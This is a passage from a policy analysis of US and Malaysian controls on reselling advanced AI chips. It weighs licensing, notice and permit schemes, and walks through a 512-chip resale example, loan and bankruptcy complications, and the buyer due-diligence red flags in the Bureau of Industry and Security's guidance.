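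The proposal's main weakness is its reliance on a clean record, which a company that has never been inspected can easily acquire. The exemption would make such a record valuable to smugglers. Super Micro was an established American manufacturer when its co-founder allegedly began smuggling, and the false end-user statements in the Singapore case might also have satisfied an official reading a form. A false notice would at least give prosecutors a signed statement to use. The November 2026 rule relies in part on a similar exemption from licensing in return for reporting, but it selects buyers by American ownership and requires the seller to report.

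Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments could introduce their system quickly because BIS and its licensing procedures already exist. This is more convincing for Nvidia and the large server builders than for a hardware dealer in Jakarta who has never filed anything with an American agency. They are also mainly concerned with terrorists and small hostile states, and suggest that China might be persuaded to guard its own chips for the same reason. A record of who holds which chips would serve that purpose well. The American controls are also meant to keep the chips away from Chinese companies, so officials need to be able to refuse a sale.

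Owners sometimes write off chips as broken or obsolete, and a dishonest owner could write off working chips and quietly resell them. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues want officials to verify that written-off chips really go out of service, as they do with old chemical and nuclear materials.

### Limits set at the first sale

A government has the most leverage over a buyer before the chips ship. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used that leverage to set terms for selling a class of fairly advanced chips to China. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

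The switch to case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from other countries, transfers within China, and sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. A company in Hangzhou might therefore be able to buy H200s from Nvidia under a license, but it would need another license to resell them to a company nearby, and that application would probably be refused.

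To get case-by-case review, the exporter must provide nine certifications. To protect American customers, it must show that the sale will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them, and that, for each chip model, the computing power it sends to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to US users. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons users, and list any customers in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, who will rent access to them. It has to describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening remote users. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims.

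None of the nine expressly forbids the buyer to resell the chips. By contrast, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. The omission has little legal effect, because a resale within China needs a license anyway. But an express promise not to resell the chips, or a promise to report any loss or movement of them, would have made the buyer's duty clearer and let the exporter enforce it by contract. BIS can still add such conditions to individual licenses.

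At the time of sale, officials learn the buyer, the quantity, the technical details and the expected remote users, but they learn much less afterwards. The laboratory finishes its work before the chips leave the country, and the Chinese buyer is then responsible for screening users. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data center in China. The burden on sellers is hard to judge from the official figures. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the additional paperwork at 28.3 hours in total. That is 17 minutes per application, which can hardly cover preparing nine certifications and arranging laboratory tests.

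### The approvals for China

License applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power under the export-control statute to publish some of them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens in its sales to Chinese companies.

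EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the released tables, dated May 11, list them as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and one subsidiary each of ByteDance and Tencent. These nine approvals cover 572,000 chips, about two-thirds of the total.

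Much of the attention to the approvals focused on Alibaba and Tencent being on the US Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under export rules, so the approvals did not necessarily breach the January rule. If a Tencent subsidiary receives 75,000 AMD chips and hands them to another company in the group, the end user has probably changed. That would be an in-country transfer, which would need a license even within the same corporate group.

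Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July 2026 that H200 shipments to China had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. EconoTimes relays a later report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses. The released tables are not enough to determine how many chips shipped after May 11. They illustrate a limit of approving the first sale, which is that someone still has to report what the company did with the approval.

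### Does resale matter if China can buy directly?

If Washington is prepared to license hundreds of thousands of AI chips for China, it may seem pointless to make a company in Kuala Lumpur seek approval to sell 160 old ones. This objection has some merit. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, and an MI325X has more. If the approved chips are all of that class, they amount to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Direct sales on that scale would also reduce smugglers' profits.

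So far, however, few of the direct sales have gone through. The license policy also doesn't extend to the best chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which is far above the 21,000 limit. Applications to sell the B200 to China still face a presumption of denial, so Chinese buyers who want it have the same reason as before to look for a reseller in Southeast Asia.

Licensed sales create a new need for resale controls. The January rule lets officials choose among Chinese buyers and exclude military users, but if approved buyers could resell freely, rejected buyers could get the chips from them. Unrestricted resale would also weaken the 50 percent cap on quantity, because chips bought in Malaysia and sent on to China would not count toward it.

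*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that even a small number of H200s will help China's AI industry and its military. If that is right, the remedy is to refuse licenses for direct sales, since a resale control cannot undo a sale that the government has approved. The case for controlling resale is therefore strongest for chips above the H200 class. For older chips, it would weaken considerably if the approved shipments went ahead in large numbers.

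### A permit from the transit country

Malaysia can enforce export rules at its own ports, while the United States has to apply its rules to Malaysian resellers from abroad. On July 14, 2025, after months of American pressure over diversion, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry began requiring a strategic trade permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or to move them through Malaysia to another country.

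Malaysia had not put these chips on its list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers unlisted goods. A trader who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such goods will be put to a restricted use must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave Malaysia. The ministry described the measure as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

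The legal basis leaves the permit requirement open to challenge. The ministry announced a requirement for all such chips, but the catch-all section depends on what the trader knows or has reason to suspect, so a dealer could argue that it had no suspicion. The phrase "US origin" could also cause disputes, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The ministry presumably meant to include American designs made elsewhere, since a permit for chips made in the United States would cover little of the trade. Adding the chips to the list by technical specification would resolve both problems.

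The permit covers goods leaving Malaysia or passing through it. The Kuala Lumpur company would need a permit to sell its servers to a buyer in Jakarta but not to one across town, and Malaysian officials would not learn of the local sale. The second owner would then need a permit to export the servers, but might be harder to find. The United States would learn of an application only if Malaysia chose to share it.

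Even so, Malaysian officials can now check whether an exporter had a permit, which is simpler than establishing whether a buyer lied to Dell. Singapore's prosecutors have lacked such a rule and have had to rely on fraud charges. The permit requirement may matter in Malaysia's inquiry into Megaspeed's local unit, although it would not cover any chips that left the country before July 14, 2025.

Smugglers can still evade Malaysia's permit requirement by describing the servers as something else on the customs form. The US government evidently did not consider the permit sufficient, because in November 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security named Malaysia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A Malaysian company selling to a buyer in Jakarta may now need approval from both the Malaysian and US governments.

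### Comparing the four

A dishonest seller can ignore any of these requirements, but the choice among them affects how much officials can do about it and how much they burden honest sellers. Licensing every transfer gives officials the most power and causes the most delay, so it makes most sense where diversion is common and China cannot buy that kind of chip directly. In lower-risk places, advance notice with a short waiting period would provide much of the same information with less burden. Limits in the first license and permits at the border are useful additions, but American officials would not learn from either about a local sale that the owner did not report.

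| Kind of permission | Burden on the seller | What officials learn | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before every transfer (AI Diffusion Rule, March 2026 draft) | High: an application and up to 90 days or more of waiting, unless an exception applies | The buyer, the chips and the intended use, before the sale | Smugglers do not apply, and industry and allies resist a worldwide rule |
| Notice from trusted owners (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Low: a report of each resale or move | Who holds the chips and where, possibly only after the sale | A good record may be misplaced grounds for trust, and late notice cannot stop a sale |
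| Limits in the original license (January 2026 H200 rule) | High for the exporter, which must supply nine certifications and laboratory tests; the buyer can resell only with a new license that officials will normally refuse | Detailed facts about the first buyer and its remote users | Little information after delivery, and few means of inspection in China |
| Permit from the transit country (Malaysia, 2025) | Moderate: a permit and 30 days' notice before the chips leave | What is leaving the country and where it is going | Local sales fall outside it, and customs declarations can be false |

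## Deciding which sales need permission

A government that chooses licensing has to decide which chips, places and buyers to cover. The November 2026 rule mainly sets its coverage by country. Anyone who sells an advanced AI chip to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US license, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets certain reporting requirements. A separate part of the rule, on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, applies worldwide.

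### Which chips the requirement covers

The five-country requirement applies to advanced computing chips and to related software and technology. Since October 2023, the main test for such a chip has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by wiring together many small chips that each fell below it.

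Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, just enough to be covered. Its 2017 predecessor, the V100, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a low performance density, so it isn't covered. The newer B200 has about seven times the A100's TPP, but selling either chip within Malaysia requires the same license.

The test applies to the chip, whatever product contains it, so a dealer can't avoid it by taking the eight H100s out of a server and selling them one at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also sets no minimum quantity in its summary of the requirement, so on that wording the sale of even one server needs a license.

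### Why these five countries

The new requirement covers five countries that the older lists left out. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced with a worldwide requirement. D:1 and D:4 are the US lists of countries that raise national-security and missile-technology concerns. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not among the five because they are on these lists, so sales there already needed a license.

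BIS says in one place that it named the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and in another because of an "unacceptable" risk. The second sounds like a stricter standard, but BIS does not explain the difference. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence, and notes that a large electronics trade or a growing data-center industry does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

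Other sources offer a good deal of evidence about the four Southeast Asian countries. Singapore has prosecuted server fraud and was the base of Megaspeed, the cloud company with some 50,000 chips unaccounted for. US prosecutors say smugglers falsely named customers in Thailand as the buyers. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 and found unused server racks without chips, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. In October, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers being shipped between two Asian countries. The shipper had declared them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

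Either side can cite the Malaysian seizure. It confirms that smugglers use the country as a route, but it also shows that local customs officers can catch them without an American license requirement.

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. None of the large public cases involved it, and it is far from the Southeast Asian trade routes. American officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish, or they may expect smugglers to move there. Either would be a reasonable ground for caution, but Brazilian companies cannot respond to the evidence if it is kept secret.

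The government also wrote the rule in an unusual way. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered the rule and also wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). This doesn't affect the rule's validity, but BIS handles the license applications, and its staff probably know more than the Treasury does about repairs, returns and used equipment.

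### Adding more countries

Smugglers can get around a list of countries by moving to one that isn't on it. The Philippines, for example, is close to Malaysia and is on none of the lists. The rule therefore lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It could respond by restricting imports, adding license requirements for chips, lowering a country's status in the US export-control system, or acting against individual companies. Import restrictions could cost a country far more than losing some chip sales, so this part of the rule targets governments as much as dealers.

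The power to add countries lets officials react quickly when the trade shifts, but it makes the rules harder to predict for owners in countries not on the list. A company in Manila that buys servers today can sell them locally without a US license, but neither the company nor its bank can be sure that will still be true in 2029. A published standard for adding countries would help, such as a certain number of confirmed diversions or a refusal to admit US inspectors, along with a way for a country to get off the list.

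### Sales within a country

BIS added the five countries to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) of its regulations, which requires licenses based on destination. The requirement covers exports and re-exports to those countries and in-country transfers within them. In-country transfers include a sale between two companies in the same country and probably a lease that gives another company possession of the servers, but not a company moving its own servers to another building for the same work.

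This requirement depends on where the chips are going, so it does not apply to a sale from Malaysia to a country outside the lists, even though Malaysia is one of the places BIS worries about.

### The exclusion for American buyers

The five-country requirement does not apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent company is. Morrison Foerster describes the qualifying buyers as US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". A consignee is the party that receives the goods, which may not be the party that uses them. For example, an American company might run a building in Johor where a Malaysian customer keeps its own servers. BIS should make clear whether having an American consignee is enough to exempt such a sale, because otherwise a Malaysian buyer could avoid the license by having its servers delivered to an American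 landlord.

The exclusion applies only if whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips meets the reporting requirements. In a local resale, that is the Malaysian seller, who may never have dealt with an American agency before. A seller who does not report has probably made an unlicensed transfer, even if the buyer was one of the largest American cloud companies.

Whether a sale needs a license depends only on the buyer's nationality. An American cloud company can buy used servers in Singapore without a license, but it needs one to sell its own old servers to a Singaporean company. This makes sense if the purpose is to control who ends up with the chips. It also gives American companies an advantage as buyers, since they can complete a purchase while a local competitor is still waiting for US approval.

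The exclusion presumably exists because American companies are easier to investigate and have more to lose. That is true of the big cloud companies, which have offices, assets and executives within reach of US courts. It is less certain for a small firm with an American address, and the Super Micro case allegedly involved the co-founder of an established American manufacturer. Limiting the exclusion to companies that BIS has already vetted would be safer but would require another approval process.

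### One sale, four possible buyers

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to sell 512 used H100s, enough to fill 64 eight-chip servers, with a combined TPP of about 8.1 million. It has offers from another Malaysian firm, the Malaysian arm of a US cloud company, a firm in Japan and the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. Assume that the Malaysian and Japanese buyers have no Chinese parent, and that none of the first three buyers would use the chips to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

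| Buyer | Is a US license needed? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Another Malaysian firm | Yes | The five-country requirement, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) |
| (b) Local arm of a US cloud company | No, if the seller meets the reporting requirements | The US-headquarters exclusion from the five-country requirement |
| (c) Firm in Japan | No, but the seller needs a Malaysian permit | Japan is on none of the US destination lists; Malaysia's permit rests on its Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
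| (d) Local subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, and officials will normally refuse it | The older requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent, and also the five-country requirement |

Only the answers for (a) and (b) depend on the new requirement. Before November 19, 2026, the seller could have sold to the Malaysian firm without a license if it had no reason to suspect diversion, and to the US cloud company without sending a report. The sale to the Chinese subsidiary already needed a license, because the controls have for years covered buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent is in China. The more lenient review policy of January 2026 does not cover such a sale.

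The sale to Japan is a re-export. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have needed US permission unless an exception applied. The seller still has to get a permit from Malaysia's trade ministry before the chips leave.

A sale across town needs US approval, while a sale to another country, such as Japan, does not. One justification for the difference is that BIS sees a lower risk of diversion in Japan. Another is that an international shipment goes through customs twice, while a local sale may leave no official record. But a smuggler could exploit the difference by naming a front company in an unlisted country as the buyer and diverting the servers on the way. The requirement would work better if sellers in the five countries also had to notify BIS of sales to unlisted countries, even when those sales need no license.

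Each resale has to be assessed again. If the Japanese firm later sells the chips back to a Malaysian company, the sale is a re-export to one of the five countries and needs a license. If the US cloud company's local arm replaces the servers in 2028 and offers the old ones to the Malaysian firm in (a), it will also need a license.

### Chip power and age

A fixed limit of 4,800 is easy to apply because a dealer can simply look up the chip model. But as new chips get faster, a larger share of used equipment will exceed the limit, including machines that matter less and less for training the most advanced AI models.

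BIS could exempt chips after a certain number of years, but age is a poor guide to risk. Chinese institutions were still buying A100s in 2025, five years after the chip came out. An age-based exemption would also give dealers a reason to misstate when a server was made.

A limit that BIS reviewed every year would be better. A natural choice would be the limits on processing power and memory bandwidth that BIS already uses for case-by-case review of direct sales to China. The H100 is within both. There seems to be little reason to make a Malaysian firm wait longer for used H100s than for new ones, or to scrutinize that local sale more than a direct sale to Alibaba. Advance notice might be enough for chips within these limits, while sales of the B200 and its successors would still need a full license.

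The objection to a local exemption is that, unlike the China policy, it would not let officials choose the buyer. Anyone in Malaysia could hold H100s and perhaps pass them on to the military users whom the China policy excludes. Requiring notice and a waiting period would partly solve this, since officials could stop a sale to a suspicious buyer.

### Small sales that add up

Requiring a license for one server seems excessive when the worry is about data centers with thousands. An exemption for small sales would spare universities, start-ups and local dealers a lot of paperwork, but it would be easy to abuse, because a seller could split the 64 servers in the example into 64 separate sales.

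A yearly limit for each buyer, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would make this harder. If the limit were 1 million TPP, a buyer could acquire 63 H100s a year, enough for seven full servers. To collect all 512 chips in a year, a smuggler would need at least nine companies that officials did not know were connected.

Such a limit works only if someone tracks each buyer's total purchases. An importer's purchases show up in customs records, but a local buyer may acquire seven servers from each of five dealers who don't know about one another. Each dealer could truthfully say that its own sale was under the limit. Exempt sales should therefore still require a short report with the buyer's name and the number of chips, so that BIS can add them up. The buyer could also certify how many chips it has acquired from others during the year, so that giving a false total would itself be an offense.

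The limit should be set in TPP rather than the number of chips. Sixty-three B200s have more than twice the processing power of 63 H100s, so a limit on the number would push smugglers toward the most powerful chips.

### Spare parts, repairs and returns

Servers break, so an operator with thousands of chips will regularly send some back. The permission requirement covers a replacement H100 but not a power supply or cooling fan, which are not AI chips.

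US rules have a license exception for servicing and one-for-one replacement of parts, and BIS has allowed its use for advanced chips under earlier controls. The supplier may replace a faulty part but may not use the exception to build up a stock of spares abroad. The old part must be destroyed or returned. These conditions help prevent smuggling, because otherwise a company could falsely report that 50 chips had failed, receive 50 new ones and sell both sets.

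The conditions suit a manufacturer's warranty better than the used market. An independent repair shop in Penang may want to stock a dozen working H100s, but it would need a license to buy them, as with any ordinary transfer. It may also be able to buy faulty chips and repair them, so BIS should apply the same rules to faulty chips as to working ones until someone destroys them. Otherwise, smugglers will describe their chips as broken to avoid the license requirement.

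Whether a return needs permission also depends on where it goes and who receives it. A shipment back to the United States is not an export or re-export, so it needs no US export license. Handing a server to Dell's Malaysian subsidiary should fall under the exclusion for American companies, but handing it to the subsidiary of a Taiwanese server builder such as Asus would not. The repair exception may cover a return to Asus, but not when the customer is returning unwanted servers for a refund. An exemption for returns to the original supplier would be low-risk, as long as the supplier recorded the serial numbers and needed permission for the next sale.

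Morrison Foerster reports that the rule kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is meant for chips moving through production. The exception matters in Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips.

### What a license costs an honest owner

BIS estimates that its standard license application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, a figure it repeated in a notice on another rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For the seller of 512 used chips, waiting for a decision and losing buyers who won't wait are bigger problems than the paperwork.

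Suppose used H100s sell for $15,000 each, so the 512 chips are worth $7.68 million, and the price is falling by 2 percent a month. The owner has borrowed $5 million against them at 12 percent a year. If the license takes three months, the chips lose about $450,000 in value and the owner pays $150,000 in interest. The wait costs the owner about $600,000, or 8 percent of the chips' initial $7.68 million value.

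Now suppose the US cloud company offers 10 percent less than the Malaysian firm but can buy at once, so the owner would get $6.91 million today. If the owner waits and BIS grants the license, selling to the Malaysian firm would yield about $7.08 million after the costs above. If BIS refuses, the owner has to go back to the US company after three months and accept 10 percent less than the chips are worth by then. On these assumptions, the owner should take the lower offer today if the chance of refusal is more than about 23 percent.

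The American buyer can work this out too and may offer less, so the license requirement can lower the price even of a sale that needs no license. The size of the effect depends on how many American companies are bidding, how strong demand is in unlisted countries, and how quickly BIS decides. If chips are scarce, competition among American and foreign buyers may keep the effect small.

A lower resale value also makes new chips more expensive to own. A data center operator that expects to get less for its servers when it sells them in three years has to charge its customers more until then. Chip designers could lose some sales, although companies that cannot easily buy used chips may buy new ones instead.

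### Loans secured by chips

AI chips are expensive enough that companies borrow against them. In 2023, the American cloud company CoreWeave raised a $2.3 billion loan with Nvidia H100s as collateral. If a borrower stops paying, the lender wants to be able to take the chips and sell them quickly, before newer models make them less valuable.

Neither the loan nor the lender's taking legal ownership is likely to count as a transfer while the borrower keeps using the chips as before. The license requirement becomes a problem when the lender wants to sell. In the example above, a lender in Kuala Lumpur could sell the 512 chips to an American company or ship them to Japan with a Malaysian permit, but it would need a US license to sell them to another Malaysian firm. An American bank would be in the same position, because the exclusion depends on who buys the chips.

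The lender will allow for this when it makes the loan. If it lends 65 percent of what it expects to recover, it will advance about $5 million against chips worth $7.68 million, or about $4.5 million if it expects the restriction to reduce the price by a tenth. Large American operators will hardly be affected because they can borrow against their general business. A young Malaysian cloud company whose main asset is its chips could find it harder to borrow at all.

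BIS could reduce this cost without giving up control over who buys the chips. When a company takes out a loan, the lender could ask BIS to approve in advance either a list of possible buyers or any buyer who meets stated conditions. The approval would have to expire after a year or two, since a suitable buyer can later come under Chinese ownership. Even so, it would give the lender something definite to rely on, whereas lenders now have to guess how officials will treat a sale several years away.

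### Sales in bankruptcy

Time is even shorter when the owner goes bankrupt. The liquidator, who sells the company's assets to pay its creditors, may have to pay rent and security costs for idle servers with no revenue. Court approval of the sale does not replace a US export license. The liquidator must either apply for one or restrict the auction to American companies and buyers in unlisted countries, which could mean fewer bids and less money for creditors.

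Officials have good reason to watch bankruptcy sales closely. A bankruptcy can release thousands of chips at once, the staff may have left, and the liquidator's duty is to get a good price. Someone could also set up a company to fail, so that its servers can be sold through a court process that makes them look legitimate. Exempting bankruptcy sales would be a mistake. It would be safer for BIS to give liquidators priority and check several bidders at once, before the auction starts.

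The definition of a transfer may also leave a gap. If a buyer acquires the failed company itself, the same legal entity still owns the chips and may go on using them as before. On the wording alone, there may be no new end user and so no transfer to license. A buyer who could not get a license for 512 chips might therefore try to acquire the company that holds them. BIS could close this gap by requiring notice whenever a company with more than a certain amount of computing power changes owners.

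### Responses from governments and industry

The Southeast Asian governments have been careful not to defend the smugglers. Singapore's digital and trade ministries responded in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang reports that the government called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their link with the country to get around other countries' laws. It was working with affected companies to understand the impact.

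Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for sending these goods to China, and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how the rule might affect operations and investment.

Malaysia has raised more practical objections. The day before the rule took effect, Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, was still seeking official details of the licensing requirements from Washington, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry planned to pass them on to all 117 approved data-center projects. Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies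 importing Nvidia's advanced chips. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

This complaint is fair, and the United States could partly address it. From now on, BIS will learn the names of many buyers in Malaysia from license applications and from the reports on sales to American companies. If BIS shared those names, Malaysian officials could check whether the buyers still had the chips. For chips that arrived before the rule, the United States would have to look for buyers in older shipping records or ask Nvidia and the server builders.

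Malaysia has also attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The five-country requirement does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia, but like the older controls, it means that a Chinese-owned data center there cannot count on getting advanced American chips.

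Data-center operators' first reaction was to wait. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, pointed out that "it's still an interim rule." Digital Realty should benefit from the exclusion when it buys chips, but many of its customers in the region will not. Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns with the agency, directly or through trade associations.

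### Deadlines and changes to the rule

The five-country requirement took effect on the day of publication, three days after BIS released the text for public inspection. Data centers already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies got 90 days to obtain a license for that service. For goods in transit, Morrison Foerster describes only a conditional 30-day grace period. A seller in Malaysia who had signed a contract but not yet handed over the servers may not qualify, because the servers were not in transit. A grace period for contracts signed before November 16, with each contract reported to BIS, would have treated such sellers more fairly without letting anyone rush through a new deal.

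The most useful change for lawful owners would be a firm time limit on BIS's review of local resales. BIS could give itself 30 days to object, after which the seller could go ahead. In the 512-chip example, that would reduce the cost of waiting from about $600,000 to about $200,000. An understaffed agency might let bad sales through by default, so the limit should apply only when the application is complete and the buyer is not already under investigation. A mistaken approval is more dangerous for B200-class chips, so BIS could reasonably keep the longer period for them.

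BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the requirement stays in force in the meantime. An interim final rule can go a long time without revision. For example, BIS took a year to issue its main revision of the October 2022 controls.

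## Checking the buyer

Two of the possible buyers for the 512 used H100s, the Malaysian firm and the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, may look much the same on paper. Each can have an office in Kuala Lumpur, local directors and a local bank account. Officials may well license a sale to the Malaysian firm but will normally refuse one to the subsidiary, so someone has to find out who owns the buyer before the seller hands over the servers.

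The reseller can meet the buyer, visit its building and look it up in the local company registry. The licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may never see the building, but can look through earlier applications and ask other departments about the buyer. Because the officer starts from what the reseller submits, the reseller's own inquiry, called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, matters even when the sale needs a license.

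### From the company's name to its plans for the chips

A check starts with the buyer's identity. Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers collect the buyer's full legal name, registration number and address, and the names of its directors, top executives and significant shareholders. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds the date of incorporation and, for new customers, a copy of the business license. The seller then searches for these names on the US government's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. The seller also checks the address, because a blacklisted business can change its name more easily than its premises.

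Tracing ownership often takes longer. Suppose the Malaysian registry shows that the buyer belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders normally cannot see who the shareholders are. The seller then has to ask the buyer who its ultimate parent is. BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign, even without proof that the parent is Chinese.

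The order should fit the buyer's line of business. BIS's standard example of a mismatch is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Mismatches are less obvious with AI chips, since banks, hospitals and game studios may all have a use for them. A company that calls itself a cloud provider can justify almost any quantity.

Premises are harder to fake because the servers need so much power. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 64 servers in the example need about 650 kilowatts, plus cooling, which is far more than an ordinary office has. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers and that the end user is authorized to operate there, and preferably to visit or send an independent auditor. It recommends extra scrutiny of sites that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, which is about 1,000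 H100 servers, or 8,000 chips. In the Super Micro case, the pass-through company allegedly ordered far more servers than it could store or use, which this kind of check can reveal. But a buyer with a real data center can still send the chips elsewhere.

The buyer should declare whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, rent out their computing power or resell them. BIS suggests that a buyer planning to resell give the next customer's name and address and promise to pass on the US export rules to that customer.

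BIS has a list of red flags for all exports, and in May 2025 it published eleven more for AI chips. The table shows the main ones from both lists.

| What the seller is checking | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Identity | Little or no online presence; suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the website; an address shared with a blacklisted party |
| Ownership | Unknown or undisclosed headquarters or ultimate parent; senior managers in common with a company on the Entity List |
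| Line of business | Little business background; goods that do not fit the business; no purchases of advanced chips before October 2022, or a sharp increase since |
| Premises | A home, law office, virtual office or freight company as the address; no known installation site; a data center that cannot confirm its power, cooling or space |
| End use and terms | Evasive answers about use; cash payment where financing is normal; refusal of routine installation or maintenance; a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |

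A company raises one of the two October 2022 red flags if it bought its first advanced chips after that date, and the other if it was already a customer and has greatly increased its orders since. Almost any AI company that has grown since 2022 will fit one description or the other, so these flags are useful mainly in combination with others.

One of the general red flags in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an uncertain license history, is particularly relevant to used equipment. If the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company offers a dealer some B200 servers, the dealer should ask whether the subsidiary had a license for them, since officials would normally have refused one. Anyone who buys, installs or services chips knowing that an earlier sale broke the rules may also be committing a violation, so a buyer of used servers has to check the seller as well.

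### What a seller must do about a red flag

A seller that sees a red flag has a duty to inquire and then to look again at everything it knows. If the buyer has a satisfactory explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or send all the relevant information to BIS, usually as a license application, and wait. If it sells anyway, BIS may conclude that it knew about any violation.

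Suppose the company buying the 64 servers is eight months old and has no website. If the founder explains that it is a new subsidiary of a Malaysian hospital group, and the group confirms this when the seller calls, that would probably resolve the red flag. If the founder says only that the investors value their privacy, the seller still doesn't know who they are.

Under the ban on "self-blinding", a company can't avoid this duty by choosing not to learn awkward facts. BIS warns that a policy of avoiding bad information would not protect a company and would usually count against it when officials set a penalty. A company also needs a procedure for reporting suspicions to senior staff. If a salesperson hears that the servers are going to Shenzhen and has nobody to tell, BIS could treat the lack of a procedure as a form of self-blinding.

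These duties are fairly weak, because they depend on information that reaches the seller in the ordinary course of business. A dealer who never visits the buyer's office will not notice that it is empty, and the checks in the May 2025 guidance are mostly recommendations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule is stricter. As part of its controls on renting computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, it requires chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country owns or controls the customer, even through other companies.

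### The headquarters test

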